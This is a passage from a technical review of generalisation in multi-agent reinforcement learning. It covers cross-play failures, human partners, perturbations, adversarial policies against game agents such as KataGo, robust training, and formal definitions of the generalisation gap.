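With ten levels, the losses on the three laser tag maps fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On small4, the third map, the loss was already down to 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five, so the last five levels added little. In these tests, players drew from their whole mixture. When they used only their top-level policy, the losses were 14.7%, 27.0% and 11.8%, which is worse on the first two maps but slightly better on small4.

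The remedy changed the partners but not the map or the rewards, so its success is further evidence that the co-players caused the loss. Training ten levels also takes far more computation than training one pair, which may explain some of the improvement. The loss shrank partly because agents did slightly worse with their own partners on two of the maps, but cross-play scores also rose a great deal, from 20.03 to 26.63 on small2 and from 5.71 to 15.90 on small4. Later methods look for more varied partners than PSRO provides.

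Some teams show no such loss. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) used a game in which two drones chase moving targets and two observers help them see the targets. Independent learners averaged 125 points with their own teammates and 129 when the researchers swapped in a policy from a different learning algorithm. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates who keep changing during training prevent an agent from settling into habits that suit only one partner. But the laser tag players also learned independently, and they lost up to 71.7%. LeRoy and Kolb tried only one new type of teammate, and their scores had standard deviations of more than 140 points, so they could easily have missed a substantial loss.

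*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) is a stronger counterexample. It compared simulated drivers from five separate self-play runs and found that their cross-play results stayed within the normal variation of self-play. Lanes and traffic directions may already determine most of what drivers would otherwise have to settle by convention.

Good cross-play scores can also be luck. *PopGen* (2026) describes a task in which agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Only one of five experiments, each with four separately trained policies, produced policies for all four landmarks. In another, all four policies settled on the western landmark, so they would have scored perfectly in cross-play without any general skill at meeting a partner. Even if each run picked its landmark at random, four runs would cover all four landmarks less than 10% of the time. A few runs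 are therefore a poor sample of the conventions a new partner might follow.

### Incompatible conventions and unfamiliar states

Two agents may fail together because they follow incompatible conventions. They may also fail because one of them brings about a state that the other never reached in training, even if they had nothing to agree on. The scores look the same in both cases, but training in more states helps only with the second problem. It can't teach an agent which convention an unfamiliar partner will follow.

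*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) shows how unfamiliar states can be mistaken for a coordination problem. In its Button Game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. He can therefore always guess correctly without knowing Alice's favourite button.

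In self-play, however, Alice learns to press only certain buttons, so Bob learns only about the bulbs those buttons light. Agents from ten separately trained pairs did well with their own partners but failed with others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

The researchers then asked how much of the cross-play gap in the original Overcooked has the same cause. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with a wider range of starting states. Ten times during training, they had every policy in the second group play with every other, saved every tenth state of these games, and started later training episodes from randomly chosen saved states. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could not develop shared conventions with the others. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

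| Kitchen layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Added states: self-play | Added states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the layouts had almost no gap before the states were added. In Forced Coordination, the added states closed nearly all of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar states, and so is unsuitable as a test of coordination with strangers. Their evidence is weaker for the Coordination Ring, where the gap shrank only from 118 points to 71, because the self-play score rose even as the cross-play score doubled. The cooks there have to move around a ring, either clockwise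 or anticlockwise, so part of the remaining gap may come from a real convention about which way to go.

Each cook in the original game sees the whole kitchen, and so has nothing to tell its partner. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to change that. Cooks see only a limited area around themselves, there are several recipes, and a sign shows which one to cook. In most of the new layouts, one cook can read the sign and the other cannot. There are three kinds of layout, each in a simpler and a harder version:

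- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe to its partner.
- In Test-Time Protocol, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a signal as they play.
- In Demo Cook, they have neither. A cook who knows the recipe can only show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives an agent's score with its own training partner and then the average cross-play score. Agents lose points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative. Other-play randomly relabels the ingredients for an agent's partner during training, and fictitious co-play trains agents with a collection of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

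| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with added states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
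| Demo Cook, Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, Wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Added states made a large difference only in the simpler Demo Cook layout. Recordings of the games show why they helped so little elsewhere. Self-play agents avoid the penalty for using the button by inventing signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. A partner from another run has learned a different signal, so it stops moving or keeps delivering the wrong soup. Seeing more states does not give them a shared signal. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) nearly closed the gap in most layouts with policies that language models wrote as code.

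Hanabi depends even more on conventions. Hu and colleagues trained 12 self-play agents that differed in their random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when playing with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

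The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a convention determines which states an agent sees. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained teams of three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. The agents developed favourite landmarks. In one team, the third agent went to landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes. The researchers then gave each agent two new partners, each of which always went straight to a fixed landmark. The third agent's team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was the free one, but in 5% or less when another landmark was free. The agent had almost never needed to go anywhere else in training, so its convention had left it unprepared to take whichever landmark was free.

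Matiisen and colleagues tried a remedy from earlier work, training an ensemble of several policies for each position in the team. This raised success with familiar partners, but agents still did worse with new ones. The policies in an ensemble start from different random values and see different training samples, but they can all still adopt the same division of landmarks. Shuffling the order in which agents appeared in each other's observations worked better because it varied what the agents had come to rely on, so an agent could no longer assume that the teammate listed first would go to a particular place. Teams trained this way did about equally well with familiar and new partners.

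### Human partners

People follow different conventions from separately trained agents, and they also move more slowly, make mistakes and adapt to their partner during a game. Carroll and colleagues tested how well self-play agents in Overcooked cope with human partners.

They first recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained programs to imitate the players. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with an imitator, and struggled to match even a second imitator in the same role. Agents trained with one imitator and tested with another did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. Agents trained with an imitator earned more than self-play agents in three kitchens and about as much in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because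 people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

Some of these habits were easy to see. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot. If a person filled the bottom one, the agent waited for soup from the top one. In the Coordination Ring, an agent usually expected its partner to move in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In the Cramped Room, agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it and another route was only one step longer.

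Carroll and colleagues considered whether the imitators had helped only by creating more varied states, regardless of whether they resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program also scored much worse with the imitator, even though it can calculate a near-optimal plan from any state. The planner was designed for a partner that moves optimally, and people play much more slowly. An agent can therefore fail with people because it misjudges their skill, even without a clash of conventions. However, the researchers could run the planner in only two kitchens, and Gessler and colleagues later showed that varied states can help a lot in some of the others.

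High cross-play scores do not guarantee success with people either. In the Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play. But when they tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, a person could stop the agents from making progress there by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that agents in the same kitchen scored 18.49 points with their original team but averaged 2.99 with ten held-out partners. Those agents had trained for only 92,160 steps and scored little even with their own team, so weak basic skills may explain part of the drop.

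Hu and colleagues saw the same with Hanabi. They asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with a self-play agent. The agent averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, but 9.15 with people, and 85% of those games ended early because the team made too many mistakes. An agent trained with other-play averaged 15.75 with the same people. Agents with the same learning algorithm and network design evidently tend towards similar conventions, which people do not share.

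### Opponents

In theory, overfitting to co-players should matter less in two-player zero-sum games, because a player who prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that expects 3 points receives 7 when its opponent errs, while in a cooperative game an agent that expects 8 points receives 1 when its partner errs. This protection holds only if the agent's policy plays well in every state, and training against a good opponent does not produce such a policy because the opponent never allows some of those states to occur.

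Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, tested this in a game whose perfect strategy is known. An attacker tries to move at least one piece up to level K. In each turn, the attacker divides all the pieces into two sets, and the defender destroys one of them. The pieces in the other set move up one level. If nᵢ is the number of pieces on level i, the potential of a position is

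φ = Σ nᵢ · 2^−(K − i).

A piece's value doubles with each level it climbs and reaches 1 at level K. If φ starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential. The surviving set has at most half of the total potential, and moving up a level doubles that, so φ never reaches 1. With K = 3 and seven pieces on level 0, for example, φ is 7/8. If the attacker splits them into four and three, the defender destroys the four. The other three move up to level 1, where φ is 3/4. The attacker splits them into two and one, and the defender destroys the two. The last piece moves up to level 2, and the defender destroys it in the next turn.

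Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker that played perfectly, from positions with a potential of 0.95. The defenders did well against it but considerably worse against a weaker attacker, whose moves should have been easier to answer. A perfect attacker divides the pieces as evenly as possible, while the weaker one made lopsided divisions, with only 10–40% of the potential in the smaller set. The defenders had had little practice with such divisions. Some did not even follow the simplest rule of the game, which is to destroy a set that contains a piece rather than an empty one. Other defenders, trained against an attacker that was still learning, did noticeably better against the weaker attacker, although neither group had met it in training. Unfamiliar states are a more likely cause than a learned convention, because the players in this game have nothing to agree on.

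Training against an opponent that is also learning does not always provide enough variety to prevent overfitting. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) trained two agents against each other in a competitive game and regularly tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. Its win rate against the random opponent fell from 73.5% after 8,000 episodes to 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training opponent stayed near 50%, because both agents were adapting to each other at the same pace. The paper describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies. However, an equilibrium policy in an evenly balanced zero-sum game would at least break even against any opponent, so the agents had probably only learned to counter each other.

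## How small a perturbation is enough to break trained agents?

Overfitted agents can fail even on maps and with partners that weren't chosen to make them fail. A perturbation is a small change to observations, actions, dynamics or co-players after training. It can be accidental, like dust on a sensor, or someone can search for the change that does the most damage. Such searches have found ways to beat even programs that play far better than any human.

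### Accidental and deliberate perturbations

In the symbols of a partially observable Markov game, the main kinds of perturbation are:

- Observation noise: agent i receives oᵢ + δ instead of oᵢ, where δ is a small error.
- Altered actions: with probability ε, another policy π̂ᵢ picks agent i's action, so the agent in effect follows (1 − ε)πᵢ + επ̂ᵢ.
- Changed dynamics: the transition probabilities T change, for example because a robot carries a heavier load.
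- A failing teammate: one partner stops or acts at random. This is the case of altered actions with ε = 1 for a single agent.
- An adversarial opponent: the rules stay the same, but a co-player has trained specifically to make the agent lose.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested 13 perturbations on 18 cooperative tasks, which involve controlling robot hands, swarms of small drones, traffic and the voltage in a power grid. They trained teams without perturbations, using 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds. They then froze the policies and tested each one repeatedly, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

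Six of the perturbations affect observations and six affect actions. Each set includes random noise, the change that looks most harmful at that moment, and changes chosen by an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They apply either to all agents at a strength of 0.1 or to one agent at 0.2. For actions, these strengths (ε) mean that an affected agent loses control of one action in ten or one in five. The last perturbation changes physical properties such as mass. Li and colleagues tested it on 50 random versions of the environment and counted only the worst result.

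Under mild perturbations, the teams with the highest ordinary returns also tended to hold up best, but this link weakened as perturbations did more damage. Teams that coped well with altered actions did not reliably cope with noisy observations, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to all agents did not reliably cope with a large one to a single agent. Li and colleagues call these abilities uncorrelated, but their statistical tests show only that correlations are significantly lower between kinds of perturbation than within them. Even so, a test with one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to how a team will handle the others.

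The training algorithm made a difference too. Agents trained with MADDPG coped better with altered actions, apparently because MADDPG adds random noise to their actions throughout training. Agents trained with MAPPO or the related HAPPO, whose policies become nearly deterministic by the end of training, coped better with noisy observations.

Changes to the environment's dynamics can do less harm. Akrout, Feriani and McLeod (2022), in *Dynamic Noises of Multi-Agent Environments Can Improve Generalization*, trained a single agent to control a simulated epidemic by choosing between a lockdown, social distancing and no restrictions. When they varied the disease's contact rate between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent's reward fell by about 8%. The reward fell by only 2.3% for another agent, which had trained on a simulation of separate individuals where infections vary by chance between episodes.

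### How one agent's error spreads

In a team, perturbing one agent soon perturbs the others. Suppose a warehouse robot stops in an aisle because of a faulty sensor. The robot behind it has perfect sensors, but it may never have learned to go round a stopped robot, because in training the robot in front always moved on. So it waits and blocks a third robot. Each robot that reacts badly makes the situation less like anything in training.

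Small error rates also add up across a team. If each of five robots loses control of one action in ten, at least one does so in about 41% of time steps (1 − 0.9⁵). A team that coordinates closely therefore spends much of its time responding to errors.

Li and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience. Robustness is the team's average return while a perturbation continues. Resilience is its average return after the perturbation stops, starting from the state the perturbation left behind. It measures whether agents can recover from unfamiliar states once their sensors and controls work normally again. Some policies performed reliably under constant noise but failed to recover from unusual starting states, often because they had encountered few such states in training.

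A shared network could make the problem worse because it gives every agent the same weaknesses. On average, teams in which all agents used one network had lower returns, robustness and resilience. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's built-in assumption that all agents follow the same policy, which no longer holds once one agent is perturbed. But sharing also made it harder for agents in the traffic and voltage tasks to learn different roles, and it helped when the agents were alike. The experiment does not separate these effects.

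### Opponents that win without playing well

An opponent can change what another agent sees by moving its own body or pieces, even though it cannot add noise to that agent's sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how much damage this can do to policies for simulated robot contests, including sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker.

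The method first freezes the policy under attack, called the victim. As in independent learning, the victim becomes part of the adversary's environment, but here it never changes, so an ordinary single-agent algorithm can search for its weaknesses. The adversary must play against the victim many times but does not need access to its network's internals.

The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, against past versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% of that. In the running game, a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

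To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner and showed it a fixed, typical starting position instead. The runner then did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of episodes, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary had barely obstructed the runner physically, so it must have won through what the runner observed.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. An opponent that moved at random and one that did not move were also unlike anything in training, but each won less than 1% of episodes in the running and sumo games, though they won 30–50% in a penalty shootout. In recordings of the victims' network activity, the adversary produced the least familiar patterns, with the random opponent only slightly behind. Most of the victims could evidently cope with unfamiliar states in general, but not with the particular ones an adversary found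 by training against them.

In sumo, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, because lying down would lose the match at once. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, adversaries had win rates of 62% and 45%, lower than those of normal opponents. The attack was much less effective with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim observes fewer of the adversary's joints, although a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

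### The attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, so better players might not have had these weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and more search steps, called visits, make it play better. It is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

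The adversary trained against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely.

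Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the restricted program. This adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a loop, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

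The adversary still plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, who do not beat KataGo. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The unmodified adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

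In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness partly to a lack of examples. Whether a group survives depends on the empty points it encloses, and a rule of thumb based on the stones next to such a point is usually right. The rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself, but these groups are so rare in self-play that the network evaluates them like ordinary ones. People usually understand the exception after a few examples.

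### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with looped groups. This nearly eliminated losses to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved program and tried two other defences.

One defence trained a copy of KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with each learning to beat the other's latest version. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose filters are local, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If local processing had caused the weakness, the new program should not have had it.

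| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | looped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | looped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
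| Vision transformer | looped group | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But each defended program lost to some new adversary, usually one that had needed far less computation than the program. All but one of these adversaries used looped groups again. The exception made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating earlier positions to stop it from recovering.

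The nine-round experiment shows most clearly that the program learned to counter the variations it had encountered, but not the attack in general. With moderate search, its final version beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, whose loops differed in size, position and the stones inside. To a human, these are minor variations on one trick, yet the next variation still worked against the program. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the cause is self-play training, or deep learning more generally, and not the convolutional network.

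These win rates are for networks from 2023 and 2024. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, because developers have added many more examples by hand. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of groups and loops to cover. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, work on particular blind spots continued through 2025, and a small network that a contributor apparently optimised for play against superhuman opponents may be fragile in unfamiliar situations.

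### Searching for the positions where a team errs most

An adversary tends to stick with the first weakness that lets it win. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a wide range of weaknesses. Their method, MADRID, changes the starting position but not the policy's opponents. They applied it to TiZero, a policy for simulated 11-a-side football that had trained for 45 days on a large computer system.

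A difficult position is not necessarily one that a policy plays badly, since even the best team may concede a goal there. MADRID therefore measures regret, the difference between what the best possible policy would achieve and what the tested policy achieves. Nobody knows the best policy for football, so MADRID substitutes a reference policy π_R. For TiZero's policy π_T and a starting position θ, the estimate is

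regret(θ) = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T).

V is the first team's average result against the second, with 1 for scoring the first goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 for no goal. Suppose TiZero, playing against itself from some position, never scores or concedes. If a reference policy takes over one side and always scores, the regret is 1. The regret can reach 2 if TiZero would have conceded on that side.

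There were 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programs supplied with the game. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and keep a separate grid of cells for each reference policy.
2. Fill some of the cells with random positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players.
3. Pick a stored position and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
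4. Play the new position four times with the reference policy and four times with TiZero, for up to 128 time steps, and calculate the average regret.
5. Store the position in the cell where the ball now is, if that cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret. Then return to step 3.

Keeping the best position for every cell prevents the search from collecting many versions of the same mistake. In the final collection, the reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of positions. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved closer to the centre, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted, and an attacker who walked with the ball could get past three of them.

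In these positions, weaker policies often did better than TiZero, so its mistakes were avoidable. Luck probably inflates some of the regret scores, because the same shot can go in or miss. Each score is an average over only four games, and the search keeps the highest of many such averages.

MADRID selected the positions behind the 70% figure because TiZero did badly in them, and some may never occur in normal play, so the figure does not estimate how often TiZero fails in a match. On random positions, TiZero was stronger than the reference policies, and the average regret was slightly below zero. KataGo likewise beats professionals in ordinary games but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. A worst-case failure proves that a weakness exists, and an adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain. Neither measures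 how often the weakness matters against ordinary opponents, and high average performance does not rule it out.

### Training for the worst case

If a set U contains all the perturbations that designers want a policy to withstand, robust training looks for

max over π of ( min over u in U of J_u(π) ),

where J_u(π) is the policy's expected return under perturbation u. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the most damaging perturbation in the set. The outer maximum picks the policy that does best under its own worst perturbation. Domain randomisation, by contrast, aims for a high average over the set. In practice, robust training usually means training an adversary to play the part of u while the policy learns to resist it, as in the nine rounds with KataGo.

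The result depends on how strong the adversary is. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains walking robots in this way, points out that the adversary may stop improving, in which case the policy overfits to weak attacks. To prevent this, the adversary gets a separate reward for making the robot fail, such as by falling. Finding strong attacks also takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

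Even a perfect solution protects only against perturbations in U. Li and colleagues cite examples from earlier robust methods. One method trained agents to withstand small disturbances to the whole team, but they failed when a large disturbance hit a single agent. Another protected against altered actions but left agents vulnerable to altered observations.

Training an agent to resist an adversary can also make it worse against normal opponents. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary alone, the adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training against both avoided most of this loss, though the normal blocker still won 57% of episodes, up from 48%. A new adversary then beat each retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by tripping it up.

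Badly chosen noise added during training can also worsen an agent's performance. Akrout and colleagues randomly altered the number of infected, susceptible and recovered people at every step of their epidemic simulation. The agent learned to order a lockdown 99% of the time, and its average reward was −0.16, compared with 0.77 for an agent trained without the noise. They tested each agent in its own version of the simulation, so some of the difference may come from the noise making the task harder.

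Whether robust training is worth a lower score in normal conditions depends on how often the worst case occurs. Suppose a standard policy scores 100 points normally and 20 under the worst perturbation, while a robustly trained one scores 80 and 60. If the perturbation occurs in a fraction q of episodes, their average scores are 100 − 80q and 80 − 20q, so the robust policy is better only if q is above one third. Engineers can estimate q for a sensor fault from how often the sensor fails. For a weakness that an opponent can exploit at will, q can rise to nearly 1 once the opponent discovers it.

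## Why is generalisation harder to define here than in supervised learning?

Whether KataGo generalises to new opponents depends on whether it faces professionals or adversaries trained to beat it. Developers of a supervised classifier usually don't need to specify which new examples they mean, because their test examples come from the same source as their training examples.

### The supervised case

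Take the program that labels photographs as dogs or cats. Its developers pick N labelled photographs at random for training and more for testing, all independently and from the same source. The loss L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so the average loss is the error rate. The generalisation gap of a program φ is

Gap(φ) = E_test[ L(φ) ] − E_train[ L(φ) ],

where E stands for the average over the photographs in each set. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition but warn against relying on the gap alone. A program that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is zero.

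Theory can limit the gap in advance. If the developers had fixed the program before choosing the photographs, the training set would work like an opinion poll, and its error rate would be close to the error rate on all photographs. Training spoils this by fitting the program to the very photographs in the poll, so a bound needs a penalty for how much the program took from them. One such bound, which *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) uses as its starting point, holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

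loss on new photographs ≤ training loss + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ].

The bound treats the network's weights as a probability distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved this distribution from one the developers fixed beforehand. With KL = 500 and δ = 0.05, the error rate on new photographs exceeds the training error rate by at most 16 percentage points if N is 10,000, and by at most 5 points if N is 100,000.

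This guarantee depends on several conditions that can all fail in reinforcement learning with several agents. The photographs all come from one source, and each is independent of the others. The program's answer to one photograph does not affect the next photograph. Every photograph also has a correct label, so it is clear what a perfect score would be.

### One agent: someone has to choose the tasks

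Even a single agent influences its own data, because its actions affect what it sees next, so supervised theory does not directly apply. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) avoids this difficulty for problems in which all the chance events can be settled before the episode, like shuffling the deck before a card game. The policy alone then determines what happens, and supervised theory applies again. The size of the paper's bound on the generalisation gap depends on how smoothly the environment, the rewards and the policy respond to small changes.

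The next difficulty is what should count as an example. In the contextual Markov decision process, the framework that Kirk and colleagues adopt, an example is a whole level. A context c, such as a random seed or a list of settings, determines the level and stays the same throughout an episode. In medicine, for instance, each patient would be a context, because patients respond differently to the same treatment. If R(π, C) is the expected return of policy π averaged over a set of contexts C, then

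Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

The order of the terms is reversed because a high return is good and a high loss is bad.

Nothing in this framework links the training tasks to the test tasks. Schäfer points out, as do Ahmed and colleagues, that the two could then be arbitrarily different, so nobody could expect an agent to generalise. Suppose a green light marks the requested shelf in every training warehouse but marks the shelves to avoid in every test warehouse. The better a robot learns its training task, the worse it does in the test. Kirk and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems, and that a method that helps with some may do harm in others. They think that proving any guarantee from the framework alone is almost certainly impossible.

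Researchers therefore add assumptions. The most common is that one generator produces both the training and test levels, as in CoinRun. Others concern structure, such as the assumption that levels which look different share the same few underlying states. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a bound that is small only if the network represents training and test environments in similar ways. The derivation also requires that similar states lead, at least approximately, to similar next states. Schäfer objects that contextual frameworks can describe a family of warehouses without capturing what makes two warehouses alike.

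### Several agents: the test also contains policies

With several agents, the test conditions include the other agents' policies. Let m be an environment, q the policies of the co-players, and U(π, q, m) the expected return of policy π with those co-players in that environment. The gap becomes

Gap(π) = E_train[ U(π, q, m) ] − E_test[ U(π, q, m) ],

where each average runs over pairs of an environment and a set of co-players. Either part of the pair can be familiar or new, which gives four kinds of test:

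| | Familiar co-players | New co-players |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar environment** | The usual test, such as a win rate in SMAC | Cross-play, such as laser tag with a partner from another run |
| **New environment** | Task generalisation, such as moving a whole team of robots to a taller warehouse | Both changes at once, such as a robot joining another company's team in a warehouse it has never seen |

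Kirk and colleagues left multi-agent work out of their survey. They note that one could treat co-players mathematically as part of the environment's dynamics, which would reduce the table to a single column. But in practice, methods for dealing with new co-players use the fact that the variation comes from other agents. The 2025 review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also separates adaptation to new tasks from adaptation to new partners.

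An agent can be tested in a familiar or new environment, with familiar or new teammates, and its scores in three of these four cases do not determine its score in the fourth. Suppose a warehouse robot scores 100 in its old warehouse with its old team, 90 in a new warehouse with its old team, and 90 in its old warehouse with a new team. With a new team in a new warehouse, it might score 80 if the two losses add up, but it might also score 10. The larger drop could occur if the robot copes with a new team by keeping to its usual routes, and with a new warehouse by relying on its team's usual division of work, because it can do neither when both are new.

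How much the two columns differ depends on the environment. In *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) contrast a motorway, where a self-driving car mostly keeps to its lane, with a roundabout, where each driver's path depends on everyone else's. Their measure, the Level of Influence, is the mutual information between an agent's reward R and its co-player's policy θ, given the agent's own policy φ:

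I(R; θ | φ) = Σ P(φ) Σ P(θ) · KL[ P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) ].

The sums run over the possible policies of the agent and of the co-player. The KL term compares the agent's rewards when it is paired with one co-player to its rewards across all co-players. The Level of Influence is zero if the co-player makes no difference to the agent's rewards, and one bit if half of the co-players always bring the agent 10 points and the other half always bring it none.

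The formula contains P(θ), the distribution of co-players, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows during training whom the agent will meet. They use policies saved at different stages of self-play instead, and they tested this approach in games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent environments. If all these policies share a habit, the measure will miss the effect of a co-player that lacks it.

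### No policy is best against everyone

A classifier's error rate also changes if the test set contains more cats. But a classifier that labels every photograph correctly is the best one for any mixture of cats and dogs. Many games have no policy like that. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the average scores against two populations of opponents are:

| Policy | 60% scissors, 20% rock, 20% paper | 60% paper, 20% rock, 20% scissors |
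|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Always scissors | 0 | +0.4 |
| Always paper | −0.4 | 0 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

"Always rock" is the best of these policies against the first population and the worst against the second. It has a gap of 0.8 if developers train an agent against the first population and test it against the second. If they swap the populations, the same policy has a gap of −0.8, meaning it scores higher in testing than in training. Choosing at random has a gap of zero in both cases because it wins as often as it loses, so a small gap is not evidence of skill here either.

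### What score was possible?

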